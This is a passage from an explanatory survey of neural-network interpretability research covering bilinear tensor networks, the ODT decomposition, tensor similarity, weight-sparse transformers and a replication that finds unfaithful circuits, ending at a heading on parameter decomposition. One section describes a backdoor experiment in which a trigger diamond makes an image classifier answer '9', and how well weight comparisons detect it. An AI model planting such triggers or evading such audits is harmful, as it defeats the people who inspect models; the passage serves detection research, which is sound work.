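A tensor is an array of numbers with any number of indices, and the number of indices is called its order. A vector has order 1, a matrix has order 2, and the array that describes a bilinear layer has order 3. High-order tensors can be very large. With 256 values per index, a tensor of order 8 has about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ entries.

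A tensor network avoids storing all these entries by expressing the large tensor as many small ones joined along shared indices. The simplest example is a product of two matrices:

$$C_{ik} = \sum_j A_{ij} B_{jk}$$

If $A$ is 1,000 by 10 and $B$ is 10 by 1,000, storing them takes 20,000 numbers, while storing $C$ takes a million. Summing over a shared index, here $j$, is called contraction.

Researchers often draw these networks as diagrams. Each tensor is a box with one wire for each of its indices, and joining two wires means contracting those indices. Wires with a loose end are the network's inputs and outputs. A matrix is a box with two wires, and joining them to each other gives the sum of its diagonal entries. A dot where three wires meet stands for element-by-element multiplication, so a bilinear layer is a dot surrounded by three matrices. The diagrams follow formal rules, so redrawing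 one according to those rules can prove that two long expressions are equal.

The coordinates on an internal wire are partly arbitrary. For any invertible matrix $M$,

$$AB = (AM)(M^{-1}B)$$

so one can change both neighbouring tensors without changing what the network computes. Dooms and colleagues use this freedom, which ReLU layers lack, to choose coordinates that are easier to understand.

### Stacking bilinear layers

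The χ-net ("chi-net"), short for "Compositionally and Hierarchically Interpretable network", has a linear embedding, a stack of $L$ bilinear layers and a linear output layer. Each bilinear layer multiplies quantities that the previous layer computed, so the highest polynomial degree the network can compute doubles with each layer. $L$ layers can compute polynomials of degree up to $2^L$, which is 1,024 for ten layers.

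Suppose that the first layer computes $h = x_1 x_2$. If the second layer could only multiply $h$ by itself, the result would be $x_1^2 x_2^2$, and the network could not output anything simpler. Dooms and colleagues therefore add a constant input of 1, which passes through every layer. The second layer can then compute

$$h(1 + h) = x_1 x_2 + x_1^2 x_2^2$$

which has a term of lower degree.

Unfolding a χ-net into a tree lets us write the whole network as a single tensor. The last layer takes two copies of the layer below as input, each of those takes two copies of the layer below it, and so on, so a three-layer network becomes a tree with eight copies of the input. The output is linear in each copy separately, and the network is nonlinear only because all eight copies are the same.

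For three layers, a width of 256 and ten outputs, the unfolded tensor has about $1.8 \times 10^{20}$ entries, even without the embedding. The layers have only about 400,000 parameters, because the copies of a layer in the tree share its weights. An algorithm can often process the tree one layer at a time without writing out the full tensor.

### Ranking directions by their effect on the whole network

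The usual way to rank the directions in a matrix is singular value decomposition (SVD), which finds perpendicular directions and measures how much the matrix stretches each of them. Applying SVD to each layer separately can be misleading, because later layers may ignore a direction that looks important. Take a linear network with two layers:

$$h_1 = 10x_1, \quad h_2 = x_2 \qquad \text{then} \qquad y_1 = 0.01h_1, \quad y_2 = 5h_2$$

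The whole network computes $y_1 = 0.1x_1$ and $y_2 = 5x_2$, so $h_2$ has 50 times as much effect as $h_1$, even though $h_1$ looks ten times as important in the first layer.

Dooms and colleagues' algorithm, ODT, ranks directions by their effect on the whole network. It has three steps:

1. **Orthogonalise.** Starting at the input, the algorithm splits each layer into a part with perpendicular directions of length 1 and a remainder, and multiplies the remainder into the next layer. In the example, the first layer becomes $h_1 = x_1$ and $h_2 = x_2$, and the second becomes $y_1 = 0.1h_1$ and $y_2 = 5h_2$. In a χ-net the remainder enters the next layer twice, because that layer reads two copies.
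2. **Diagonalise.** Working back from the output, the algorithm computes a Gram matrix for each wire, which measures how strongly the rest of the network responds to each direction there. The eigenvectors of this matrix become the new coordinates, and the eigenvalues rank them. In the example, the eigenvalues are 0.01 for $h_1$ and 25 for $h_2$.
3. **Truncate.** The algorithm removes the directions with the lowest rank. Removing $h_1$ would discard only 0.04% of the total.

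The running time is $O(L \cdot h^4)$, where $L$ is the depth and $h$ is the width, so doubling the width multiplies the time by 16. According to Dooms and colleagues, memory is usually the tighter limit, because each layer needs an array with about $h^3$ entries. At a width of 4,096, which is common in models with several billion parameters, that is about 69 billion entries per layer.

The algorithm also has an error bound. If truncation discards a small enough share of the total at every wire, the weights of the truncated network, taken as one large tensor, stay within a chosen percentage of the original. However, the permitted share shrinks quickly with depth because it is inversely proportional to the number of wires in the unfolded tree, which is $2^{L+1} - 1$ for $L$ layers. To guarantee an error of at most 10%, truncation may discard about 0.07% at each wire in a network with three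 layers, but only about 0.0001% in one with 12. The bound covers only the weights, and Dooms and colleagues leave a bound on the loss to future work.

### A test on house numbers

Dooms and colleagues tested the algorithm on a three-layer χ-net that classifies digits in photographs of house numbers with about 85% accuracy. They could remove about 70% of the network's internal dimensions without any loss of accuracy, and about 90% with a small loss.

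The "effective dimension" of a wire is roughly the number of directions that carry most of the weight. ODT found far fewer of them than SVD did when the researchers applied it to each layer separately:

| Wire | SVD | ODT |
|---|---|---|
| After the embedding | 83.4 | 2.1 |
| After layer 1 | 165.9 | 3.3 |
| After layer 2 | 100.5 | 13.3 |
| After layer 3 | 229.2 | 5.7 |

The first two wires have such low effective dimensions because the first two layers mostly multiply signals by the constant 1, which is a linear operation. These multiplications account for about 90% of the size of those layers' weights. Without the constant, every wire has an effective dimension of about 14.

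Because the early layers are almost linear, the researchers could trace eigenvectors from the last layer back to the pixels. The most important eigenvector for each digit looks like a typical example of that digit. For the digit 5, the negative eigenvectors correspond to a stroke that would close the top and turn the 5 into a 9. The researchers also used the eigenvectors to explain how the network classified an image of a 3 that looked rather like a 9. A feature for 9 had the largest positive effect, but many small negative effects pushed the score for 9 slightly below the score for 3.

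These results are good evidence that a global ranking finds structure that a layer-by-layer ranking misses. They are weaker evidence that the method can explain deep networks, because depth adds little to this network's accuracy. A χ-net with a single layer got 83.8% of the digits right, only 1.6 points less than the three-layer network, while a linear model got 23%. One quadratic step evidently accounts for most of the accuracy, and researchers could already interpret a single step.

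The paper's abstract says that χ-nets "retain equal accuracy", but its own results show ReLU networks ahead at every depth:

| Number of layers | χ-net | ReLU network | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.8% | 85.7% | 1.9 |
| 2 | 84.2% | 86.4% | 2.2 |
| 3 | 85.4% | 87.3% | 1.9 |
| 4 | 86.5% | 88.0% | 1.5 |

The χ-nets therefore made about one eighth to one sixth more mistakes. The gap may be wider when data is scarce. According to the CompInterp tutorial, compositional networks stop improving sooner than ReLU networks when trained repeatedly on the same data.

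### Important for which inputs?

ODT measures importance by the size of the weights, so it counts every combination of inputs equally, including those that never occur. This is useful for safety, because a dataset may not contain the input that triggers a dangerous behaviour. But a direction can also rank highly even if it has no effect on any real image or text.

Both sides of this are visible in a later method for comparing two networks. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, define the "tensor similarity" of networks $A$ and $B$ as

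$$\text{sim}(A, B) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[A(x) \cdot B(x)\right]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\left[|A(x)|^2\right]\; \mathbb{E}\left[|B(x)|^2\right]}}$$

where the averages are over random inputs $x$ from a Gaussian distribution. If the networks are compositional, one can calculate these averages from the weights without running either network. The result is 1 only if the two networks compute the same function, apart from a positive scaling factor.

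For example, let $A = x_1 x_2$ and $B = x_1 x_2 + 0.5\,x_3 x_4$. Their similarity is $1/\sqrt{1.25}$, or about 0.89. If $x_3$ and $x_4$ are never active together in the training data, the networks give identical outputs on all of it. The similarity score is the same whether the extra term is a hidden backdoor or irrelevant.

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues tested the backdoor case. They trained a bilinear network on images of house numbers, then trained it further with some images that had a small black diamond in the corner and the label "9". The network learned to answer "9" for 96% of images with the diamond and remained accurate on ordinary images. They then compared versions of the network saved before and after the attack. In the table, a higher number means the measure separates the two groups more clearly.

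| Measure | Separation |
|---|---|
| Outputs on ordinary images | 0.09 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |
| Weights, compared matrix by matrix | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, output for "9" only | 0.43 |

Tensor similarity detected the change without any images of the diamond. But the score of 0.43 depends on knowing that the attack involved the digit 9. In a post about *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, the researchers admit that using this knowledge would be cheating in practice, although they say one can use the weights to trace the change mostly to that digit. The comparison also needs a version of the network from before the attack, which an auditor may not have, and it shows where two networks differ but not what the difference does.

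In the same study, the researchers trained a single bilinear layer on addition modulo 113. The layer kept reorganising after it began getting unseen sums right, and the frequencies it used settled only near the end of training. Tensor similarity tracked these changes without anyone having to work out the layer's algorithm first.

One test of how much the Gaussian assumption matters involved training small networks to find the second-largest of four numbers, using nine kinds of input. For eight of them, the correlation between tensor similarity and the similarity of the networks' real outputs was above 0.9. For the ninth, the last number was always −10, which was almost never the answer, so many weights had no effect on the result and the correlation fell to 0.61.

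Language may be closer to the exception, because nearly all possible sequences of tokens are nonsense. A reader of the post objected that, in language models, the score would mostly reflect differences on random strings. One of the researchers replied that this was "a feature (not a bug)" for him, and that one could also weight the score by the statistics of a chosen dataset. That would make the score more relevant but also dependent on data. The CompInterp project page describes weights and data as "a unified modality", and Dooms and colleagues say they are working on including the dataset in their decomposition. Researchers can do the calculation without a dataset, but they may still need one to decide which results matter.

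Measuring similarity is also inexact for deeper networks, because two networks can compute the same function while multiplying their inputs in a different order. Correcting for this completely would mean writing out the full tensor, which is enormous. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues instead correct for it one layer at a time, which they call a very tight approximation. But $(x_1 x_2)(x_3 x_4)$ and $(x_1 x_3)(x_2 x_4)$ are the same function, and if two two-layer networks compute it in these two ways, the layer-by-layer correction alone gives a similarity of 0 instead of 1. Such rearrangements are probably uncommon between saved versions of one network, which is what the researchers compared, but they could matter more between networks trained separately.

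### Exact effects and long formulas

The claim that one can calculate a feature's effect exactly needs some explanation, because the effect still depends on the input. Suppose that one output of a bilinear layer is $x^\top Q x$. Adding a feature with direction $v$ and strength $a$ changes it by

$$2a\, x^\top Q v + a^2\, v^\top Q v$$

The second term depends only on the feature, but the first also depends on the other active features. If the layer computes $x_1 x_2$, raising $x_1$ by 1 changes the output by $x_2$. The weights therefore give an exact rule for the feature's effect on every input, rather than a single number. This is still much more than a ReLU layer offers.

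The rule becomes very long in a deep network. A polynomial of degree 8 in 256 variables can have about 500 trillion terms for each output. The effective dimension in the house-number network suggests that 14 directions may be enough, but even then there could be about 320,000 terms. Researchers can calculate any one of these terms exactly, but there are too many for anyone to read.

Reading one layer at a time avoids multiplying everything out, but it only helps if each layer has few connections. In the house-number network, the first two layers were sparse after ODT and the last was denser. One of the researchers said in the discussion of the tensor similarity post that ODT leaves fewer directions but connects them densely between layers, which makes later features hard to explain in terms of earlier ones. Dooms and colleagues expect deeper models to contain complex interactions across layers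 that are harder to understand.

*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a good explanation should describe each part well enough for someone to reconstruct what that part computes, and that the shortest such explanation is preferable. The paper's example is a small classifier that labels animals and their colours. Describing it as one large matrix takes 2,096 bits. Splitting it into parts reduces this to 1,824 bits, and removing a needless connection between the animal and colour parts reduces it to 1,744.

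The shortest description is also the easiest to understand in this example, but Gauderis and colleagues acknowledge that this need not be true in general. Their argument that compression helps people understand a model relies partly on a conjecture that humans can understand most of the important things an intelligent system does. They suggest using tensor networks to search for short descriptions automatically, but leave this to future work.

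### From stacked layers to transformers

A χ-net has no attention, and the usual kind of attention is not a tensor because of the softmax function. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues use bilinear attention, which replaces softmax with a product of two scores. A head that compares position $i$ with position $j$ computes

$$\left(x_i^\top Q_1^\top K_1\, x_j\right)\left(x_i^\top Q_2^\top K_2\, x_j\right)$$

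and multiplies the result by the information it copies from position $j$. The output is a polynomial of degree 5, because each score contains two inputs and the copied information contains one more. Unlike the shares that softmax produces, these products can be negative and do not have to add up to 1.

Negative values make the weights somewhat harder to read. *Ambitious Mech Interp w/ Tensor-transformers on toy languages* (2026), a project proposal, describes a model trained on an artificial language with known rules. A table computed from the weights clearly shows that "alice" is usually followed by "sees", sometimes by "helps" and occasionally by "finds". The language also has four rules that link words further apart, such as "beach", then "big", then "at". Two of these appear as positive entries in the attention table. The other two appear as negative entries, which become positive when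 multiplied by a negative entry in the table for what the head copies. Someone who read the attention table as they would an ordinary transformer's would get those two rules backwards.

Normalisation is the other obstacle. A bilinear layer squares the scale of its input, so doubling the input to three stacked layers multiplies the output by 256, and training such a stack without normalisation is very unstable. Dividing by an average size, as Dooms and colleagues did for house numbers, keeps the network exact because one can merge the average into the weights after training. However, the CompInterp tutorial warns that this fails when inputs vary a lot in size. The usual alternative is to divide each input by its own length, which is not a polynomial operation. This preserves the proportions between terms within a layer, but the layer's contribution relative to the rest of the residual stream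 then depends on the input, so the weights alone no longer give the exact result.

According to the tutorial, the modified transformers generally match the loss of ordinary ones up to the size of GPT-2, though this may not hold for larger models or other tasks. Other results are less consistent. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues base their case for bilinear attention partly on the same 500-million-parameter models in which bilinear MLPs did about as well as SwiGLU. The fully bilinear version needed about 4% more training data to reach the same loss and had about 10% more parameters. In earlier runs at the size of GPT-2 Small, the bilinear versions did much worse, possibly because the training recipe had been designed for softmax attention. The larger models also normalised their queries and keys, so they were not entirely tensor networks.

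Bilinear attention might be faster on long texts, because its running time can grow linearly with the length of the text instead of quadratically. With heads of size 128, it needs fewer operations than softmax attention on texts longer than about 16,000 tokens, but each head can represent a narrower range of attention patterns.

There is much less evidence about whether these transformers are easier to explain. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues applied tensor similarity to a two-layer, attention-only language model with 2.9 million parameters. They found distinct stages of training that other measures blurred together, but did not investigate what the model learned at each stage. They suggest extending path expansion to deeper models that include MLPs, but have not yet done so. Standard MLPs made this impossible in 2021. One member of the team, who recommends tensor transformers to other researchers,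 wrote in 2026 that he still could not interpret one the size of GPT-2 Small.

Other researchers apply tensors to existing networks instead of training new ones. *Tensorization is a powerful but underexplored tool for compression and interpretability* (2025) discusses reshaping a network's weight matrices into higher-order tensors and approximating them with smaller tensors. This can compress a model, but it leaves the original activation functions in place, so researchers still cannot combine the layers exactly.

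### Interference remains

Stacking bilinear layers does not remove the interference between overlapping features. Filtering out useless connections was difficult in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, where the multiplications between units were also exact. The superposition section of the CompInterp tutorial is still empty.

ODT produces perpendicular directions, so it has the same difficulty with superposition as the eigenvectors of a single layer. In the discussion of tensor similarity, one of the researchers said that rotating the directions can make the connections between layers somewhat sparser, but that keeping the directions perpendicular limits how sparse the connections can become. The tutorial recommends combining its decompositions with methods based on sparsity, such as sparse autoencoders.

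Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026) make a start on this in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*. A feature in an ordinary sparse autoencoder measures how far an activation points in one direction, whereas a feature in a bilinear autoencoder is a quadratic function of the activation, so it can cover several directions at once. For example, if a model arranges related concepts in a circle, a single bilinear feature can describe the circle, while an ordinary autoencoder might need several. Researchers can also add and compare these features using only their weights.

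These autoencoders were trained on the activations of the 0.8-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5, an existing language model. Features that combined several directions reconstructed the activations better than features with one direction. Most of these multi-direction features needed no more than about five dimensions. One of them responds to the word "drug" and places it between common addictions such as coffee, smoking and alcohol.

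Autoencoders whose training encouraged sparsity to similar degrees covered more than 90% of the same space, but their individual features agreed only 15% to 50%. An explanation based on individual features would therefore depend partly on which autoencoder a researcher trained. The researchers suggest asking which set of features is easiest to understand, rather than which is the true one. They have not yet ablated any of these features, so it is not known whether the model's answers depend on them.

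## Does training with sparse weights give circuits that can be trusted?

Researchers can multiply the layers of compositional networks together, but the result can still contain far more connections than anyone can read. Another approach is to train a model that has very few connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers in which as few as one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Some circuits in these models are small enough to draw in full, weight by weight. It is less certain that the drawings match what the models do, and a 2026 replication found several circuits that did not match.

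### Training with most weights at zero

The models resemble GPT-2 but learn only Python code. Most have eight layers and a 2,048-dimensional residual stream. Each training step has two parts:

1. The optimiser updates all the weights as usual.
2. In each weight matrix, the program keeps the entries with the largest magnitudes and sets the rest to zero.

The share of nonzero weights starts at 100% and falls to its target over the first half of training. A weight set to zero can become nonzero again if a later update makes it large enough. Training also limits activations mildly, leaving about a quarter of the values at each node location nonzero.

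A neuron with few connections cannot easily spread a concept over many residual channels (the individual coordinates of the residual stream). In a separate post, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao argues that the method's big advantage is certainty that the interactions are sparse and contain no interference weights. This holds only if the neurons and channels are themselves the right features. Gao and colleagues found that their models still spread some concepts over several nodes that also do other things, especially on more complex tasks, though much less than dense models do.

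### Finding the smallest circuit for a task

The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. One is to close a string with the same type of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. Another is to decide whether a variable holds a set or a string.

Each node is a single neuron, a single attention channel, or a read from or write to a single residual channel. Each nonzero weight between two nodes is an edge. For every task, a program learns a mask over nodes, whereas Edge Pruning learns one over edges. The program fixes removed nodes at their average activation over the training data, and minimises both the prediction error on the task and the number of nodes kept. The target is a loss of 0.15, or a probability of about 86% for the correct answer on a typical prompt.

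At equal overall loss, the circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense one. The main measure of size was the number of edges, which somewhat favours sparse models by construction. If 100 nodes feed another 100 in a dense model, there are 10,000 edges between them, while a sparse model may have only a handful. Ablating a circuit badly damaged performance on the task, so the circuits passed a basic test of necessity.

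Making a model sparser without changing its size gave smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making the model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights gave smaller circuits and better predictions. More training data also improved predictions but generally made the circuits larger.

### Closing a quotation mark

The simplest circuit that Gao and colleagues describe closes strings. It has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and works in two steps:

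1. The first MLP layer computes two values at the opening quotation mark. A "quote detector" is positive for either kind of mark. A "quote type classifier" is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. At the end of the string, a later attention head finds the opening mark using the detector and copies the classifier's value. A positive value raises the score of a closing double mark, and a negative one raises that of a single mark.

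The head's query, the signal that determines what it attends to, seemed to be the same at every position. To check this, the researchers held the query constant across all the training data. The model's loss rose by 0.000026 nats, compared with 0.000147 when they set the query to zero. Treating the query as constant is therefore not exact, but it raises the loss only slightly.

The circuit's four main components have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the task uses 9 of them. The researchers think this is few enough that someone could have found the circuit by inspecting the weights, without choosing a task first. But some of the circuit's nodes also respond to other things in ordinary code.

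### Counting brackets

A harder task is to close a Python list with "]" if it is flat and "]]" if it is nested. The circuit for this does not keep a running count. It takes an average:

1. The embedding of an opening bracket activates a "bracket detector".
2. An attention head attends about equally to every token so far, so its output is the average of the detector. With $k$ opening brackets among $n$ tokens, the output is proportional to $k/n$.
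3. A second head turns this average into a yes-or-no answer. If the average is above a threshold, the head raises the score of "]]".

Suppose the threshold is 0.15. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, so the model correctly closes a nested list with "]]". One bracket gives 0.1, so the model writes "]". But if the nested list grows to 20 tokens, its two brackets also average 0.1, and we would expect the model to mistake it for a flat list.

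The unpruned model did make this mistake on long lists, and the error tracked the activation of the channel that carries the average. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists. Putting a comment with unmatched opening brackets before a flat list could cause the opposite error.

These predictions are the best evidence in the paper, because they concern the whole model's behavior on inputs that were not used to find the circuit. The dense models' failures suggest that they also take an average, but do not establish it, because a model could fail on a long list for other reasons.

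The bracket circuit needed more tidying by hand, so the researchers removed some redundant parts and rescaled two activations to compensate. The six channels in their description have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the parts they left out have another 1,217. They doubt that anyone could trace this circuit without data from the task. They interpreted three circuits in all, chosen because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day.

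### Cost and scale

Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. AI chips are fast because they multiply large, solid blocks of numbers. On an Nvidia H100, the units that do this perform about 989 trillion operations per second, while the units that can handle scattered nonzero weights perform about 60 trillion. Better software would narrow the gap, but Gao and colleagues do not expect it to close, so they rule out interpreting or training frontier models this way.

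The researchers also had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A year later, *Understanding AI from the Inside* still lists both problems. In a comment on leogao's announcement, *weight sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale to a model's high-level goals and principles, which presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels. The researchers expect the circuits for complex behaviour to be extremely large, and think other AI systems may have to interpret them.

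One proposal is to build sparse models about as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, and look for patterns that recur in larger dense models. This depends on sparse and dense models working alike. So far, the evidence is that the same tokens are easy or hard for both to predict, about as consistently as for two dense models trained from different starting points. That is compatible with similar mechanisms but provides little direct evidence of them.

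### Connecting sparse and dense models

Gao and colleagues also tried to use a sparse model to explain a particular dense one. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges", which translate between the two models' activations before every attention and MLP layer. Besides ordinary prediction, they trained for accurate translation in both directions. They also trained hybrid runs to match the dense model's usual prediction. In these runs, one model computes the first layers, a bridge translates the result, and the other model computes the rest.

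A researcher can then change one understandable node in the sparse model and translate the change into the dense model. In one example, the prompt contained a string that opened with a double quotation mark. The researchers set the sparse model's "quote type" channel to its value for a single mark and passed the change across the bridge, which made the dense model much more likely to close the string with a single mark. In a second example, they changed a channel that responds to lines that start with words such as "if" and "while" and should therefore end in a colon. The dense model became more likely to write a colon after "return True", but the effect was weaker.

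The experiments tested two hand-picked nodes in small, four-layer models. They show that the bridges can find directions that influence the dense model's answer. Explaining the dense model's circuits would also require evidence that it computes those directions in the same way as the sparse model, which the experiments do not provide.

Another option is to rewrite a trained model's weights. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, approximate each weight matrix as a product of two sparse ones:

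$$W \approx AB$$

Each unit between $A$ and $B$ reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs, so it can serve as a node. The conversion replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small, keeping about a third as many nonzero weights. The loss was 3.90 before fine-tuning and 3.44 after, compared with 3.45 for a model trained from the start with the same number of nonzero weights. The conversion used 20.6 million tokens and the sparse training used 2.9 billion, but the conversion also benefited from all of GPT-2's original training. As with the bilinear version of TinyLlama, the extra training may have changed the model's mechanisms.

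Sparse weights do not guarantee small circuits. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports that removing 70% of an image model's weights after training made its circuits larger. In one comparison, the circuits for different image classes grew from 19.8% of the nodes to about 20.9%. The smaller circuits that OpenAI found therefore seem to depend on training the model under a sparsity constraint, not just on having many zero weights.

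### A replication finds unfaithful circuits

In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (2026), Jacob Drori trained three sparse models and a dense one, each with only two layers, on simple English stories. He used three tasks: choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, a simplified version of indirect object identification, and deciding whether a sentence ends in a question mark.

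The main result mostly held up. On the first two tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one, even though Drori counted nodes instead of edges. On the third, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. The circuits looked interpretable, but when he compared them with the complete models, he found four kinds of mismatch.

First, pruning could find a circuit for a nonsensical task. Drori changed the pronoun task so that the correct continuation was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, as in "when leo went to the woods, is". With about 30 nodes, the pruned model got more than 95% of these prompts right. The real task took only about 10, so the nonsensical task was harder. But the model had no reason to learn such a rule, so the circuit is more likely a product of the pruning search. Earlier researchers had found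 that a well-chosen mask can make even an image network with random weights perform well.

A pruned model could also work without a step that the complete model relied on. In the complete model, one attention head attends strongly to the name before predicting "he" or "she", but the pruned version of that head attends equally to every word. It still works because the only signals left for it to copy are strong on names and almost absent elsewhere. Someone who read the pruned circuit would miss how the complete model finds the name.

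Some nodes changed meaning after pruning. One was negative on female names in the pruned model but positive on male names in the complete one. Another distinguished questions from statements only after pruning.

The last mismatch was that many pruned circuits failed on new prompts that the complete model did well on. In "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", a model can find the right pronoun by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. Both rules work when the names differ in gender, as they did in every prompt used for pruning. If "mia" is replaced with a male name such as "alex", the first rule still gives "him" but the second gives "her". The complete model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81% on prompts with two names of the same gender, so it cannot have been using the second rule alone. Drori ran the pruning 100 times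 from different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of those 77 found only the second rule and gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on the same-gender prompts.

Drori concludes that the pruning method is flawed, but says his results are weak evidence about whether sparse training is promising. He did not test OpenAI's own circuits. He set removed nodes to zero instead of their averages because this usually gave smaller circuits, and later wondered whether averages would have been more faithful. With averages, the pronoun circuit would have needed about 100 nodes. The published bracket circuit has better support than the ones he criticises, because it correctly predicted mistakes by the complete model. For most of the 20 tasks, though, the main evidence is circuit size and ablation, and Drori found that a small circuit with a low loss can be wrong.

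Results from another group also suggest caution. When Yan and colleagues ablated circuits in their own sparse-trained model, performance barely fell or even improved on two of four tasks, including indirect object identification. Their model kept about a third of its weights and had no limit on activations, so it is only loosely comparable to OpenAI's sparsest models.

### Making the pruning harder to fool

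The pruning program can raise the correct answer's score while weakening the signal for it, because normalisation rescales the residual stream to a standard size. Suppose the vector before the last normalisation has length 10, with 1 unit pointing towards the correct answer, so that direction makes up 0.1 of the rescaled vector. If pruning removes most of the other signals, the vector might have length 1, with 0.5 units pointing towards the answer. The useful signal has halved, but it now makes up 0.5 of the rescaled vector, so the answer's score is five times as high.

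To prevent this, Drori fixed the normalisation's rescaling factors at their values in the complete model, which made the circuits much larger. On prompts with two names of the same gender, the circuits generalised better in one model but worse in a smaller one. Fixing the factors therefore prevents one problem but does not make the circuits reliable.

A commenter on the post who works on parameter decomposition raised a more general problem. Pruning can remove nodes selectively, so that the remaining effects add up to the desired answer. Suppose that four nodes change an answer's score by +2, +2, −3 and −1. These effects cancel, so the complete model does not favour the answer. Keeping only the first two nodes raises the score by 4, which looks like a working circuit.

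The commenter's remedy is to remove random subsets of the nodes outside the circuit, or to have a program search for the subsets that do the most damage. In the example, removing only the third node gives a score of 3, removing only the fourth gives 1, and removing neither gives 0. If the outside nodes were really irrelevant, the score would hardly change. The search needs limits, because it could break even a faithful circuit by exploiting random noise. The commenter's team makes it choose one set of removals for a whole batch of prompts. (Goodfire's *interpreting lm parameters* applies the same principle when training a decomposition, by requiring that unneeded components be removable in any combination.)

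Causal scrubbing is stricter still. A circuit must keep working when a supposedly irrelevant node is given any value it takes on training data, and when values that supposedly mean the same thing are swapped. Gao and colleagues say that their circuits do not fully pass, and that even the first requirement was much harder to meet than the mean-ablation test. They consider mean ablation a better guide than patching between paired prompts, because patching misses parts that respond to what the prompts share, such as the variable name in their task about sets and strings. Drori thinks causal scrubbing is on the right track but may be too strict.

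Training can also make a circuit small enough for researchers to test every subset of it. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) repeatedly removes the connections in a model that matter least for a behaviour, then trains a small set of added weights so that the remaining connections reproduce the original output. The final circuit predicted the original model's failures better than a circuit of the same size found without the extra training. But the training changes how the model produces the behaviour, so passing every subset test would not show that the original model used this circuit.

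Similar questions arise when activations are sparse instead of weights. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories with only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer active at a time. For 14 of 15 prompts, they found circuits of at most 50 neurons that gave the predicted word at least 95% of its usual probability, and the median size was 12. They too searched for neurons that work when all the others are set to zero, so the small size alone is weak evidence. Their main example has more support, because removing 11 neurons on the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to" cut the probability of "eat" to about a fifth, and reversing a hunger-related neuron made unrelated verbs more likely.

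### Interpreting one weight at a time

Researchers can avoid pruning by studying single weights in the complete model. In April 2026, Lin, Chanin and Hanna released a tool for exploring OpenAI's sparse model, with a warning that it was not fully validated (*Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*). They also described Weightpedia, a project to write a short program for each weight that predicts when the weight matters.

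The first full results appeared in July. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, set one MLP weight at a time to zero and recorded which predictions changed. They gave the most affected passages to a language model, which proposed up to 100 short Python functions, such as one that is true on the words "import" and "from". They then scored each function in two ways:

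- **Recovery** is the share of the weight's effect on the loss that returns when the weight operates only where the function is true.
- **Inverse** is the share that returns when the weight operates only where the function is false.

Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010. If restoring it only where the function is true leaves an increase of 0.0001, recovery is 0.9. If restoring it only where the function is false leaves an increase of 0.0009, the inverse is 0.1. A weight counts as interpretable if recovery is at least 0.75, the inverse is at most 0.25, and the function is true at no more than half of all positions. The last condition excludes functions that would meet the first two just by being true almost everywhere.

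| Model | Nonzero weights that pass on new text | Pass reliably over ten more samples |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse code model | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse story model | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense story model | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The comparison between the two story models is the most informative, since they share an architecture and training data. The share of weights that are reliably interpretable is over six times as large in the sparse one. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with a large effect on the loss passed the test. The rates depend on which language model writes the functions. They differed by up to 30 percentage points in an easier version of the test, but the order of the four models stayed the same.

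Individual weights can also reveal details that a neuron's label leaves out. One neuron in the code model that responds to numbers has nine nonzero input weights, and different weights matter for one-, two- and three-digit numbers. In Drori's sparse model, a neuron that seems to detect verbs of speech also has inputs that suppress it on verbs such as "thought" and "believed".

One weight in the quote-closing circuit helps stop the model from closing a string too early. Functions given only the current token failed, with a best score of −0.98, because a quotation mark looks the same whether it opens or closes a string. When the functions were also given the eight previous tokens, the score rose to 0.83. Other weights may fail the test only because a short function cannot express what they depend on, such as whether a phrase refers to a person.

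Most of the nonzero weights in both sparse models did not pass reliably. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim note that even a perfect score would only show when a weight matters, not what it computes, and a list of separate descriptions does not explain how the weights work together.

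## Can an existing model's weights be split into separate mechanisms?

Sparse training requires a new model, and most individual weights in such a model are still hard to explain. Parameter decomposition starts from an ordinary trained model and splits its weights into parameter components, each of which should do one job. A component doesn't have to correspond to a single weight, neuron or attention head. Unlike a transcoder, parameter decomposition keeps the model's own architecture, because any combination of components is a set of weights the model could have had.

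*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) is the most developed attempt to split a model's weights into separate mechanisms. It decomposes all the attention and MLP matrices of a small language model. The resulting components are interpretable and allow some precise edits to the model, but they only partly meet the requirements that define them.

### What the components have to do

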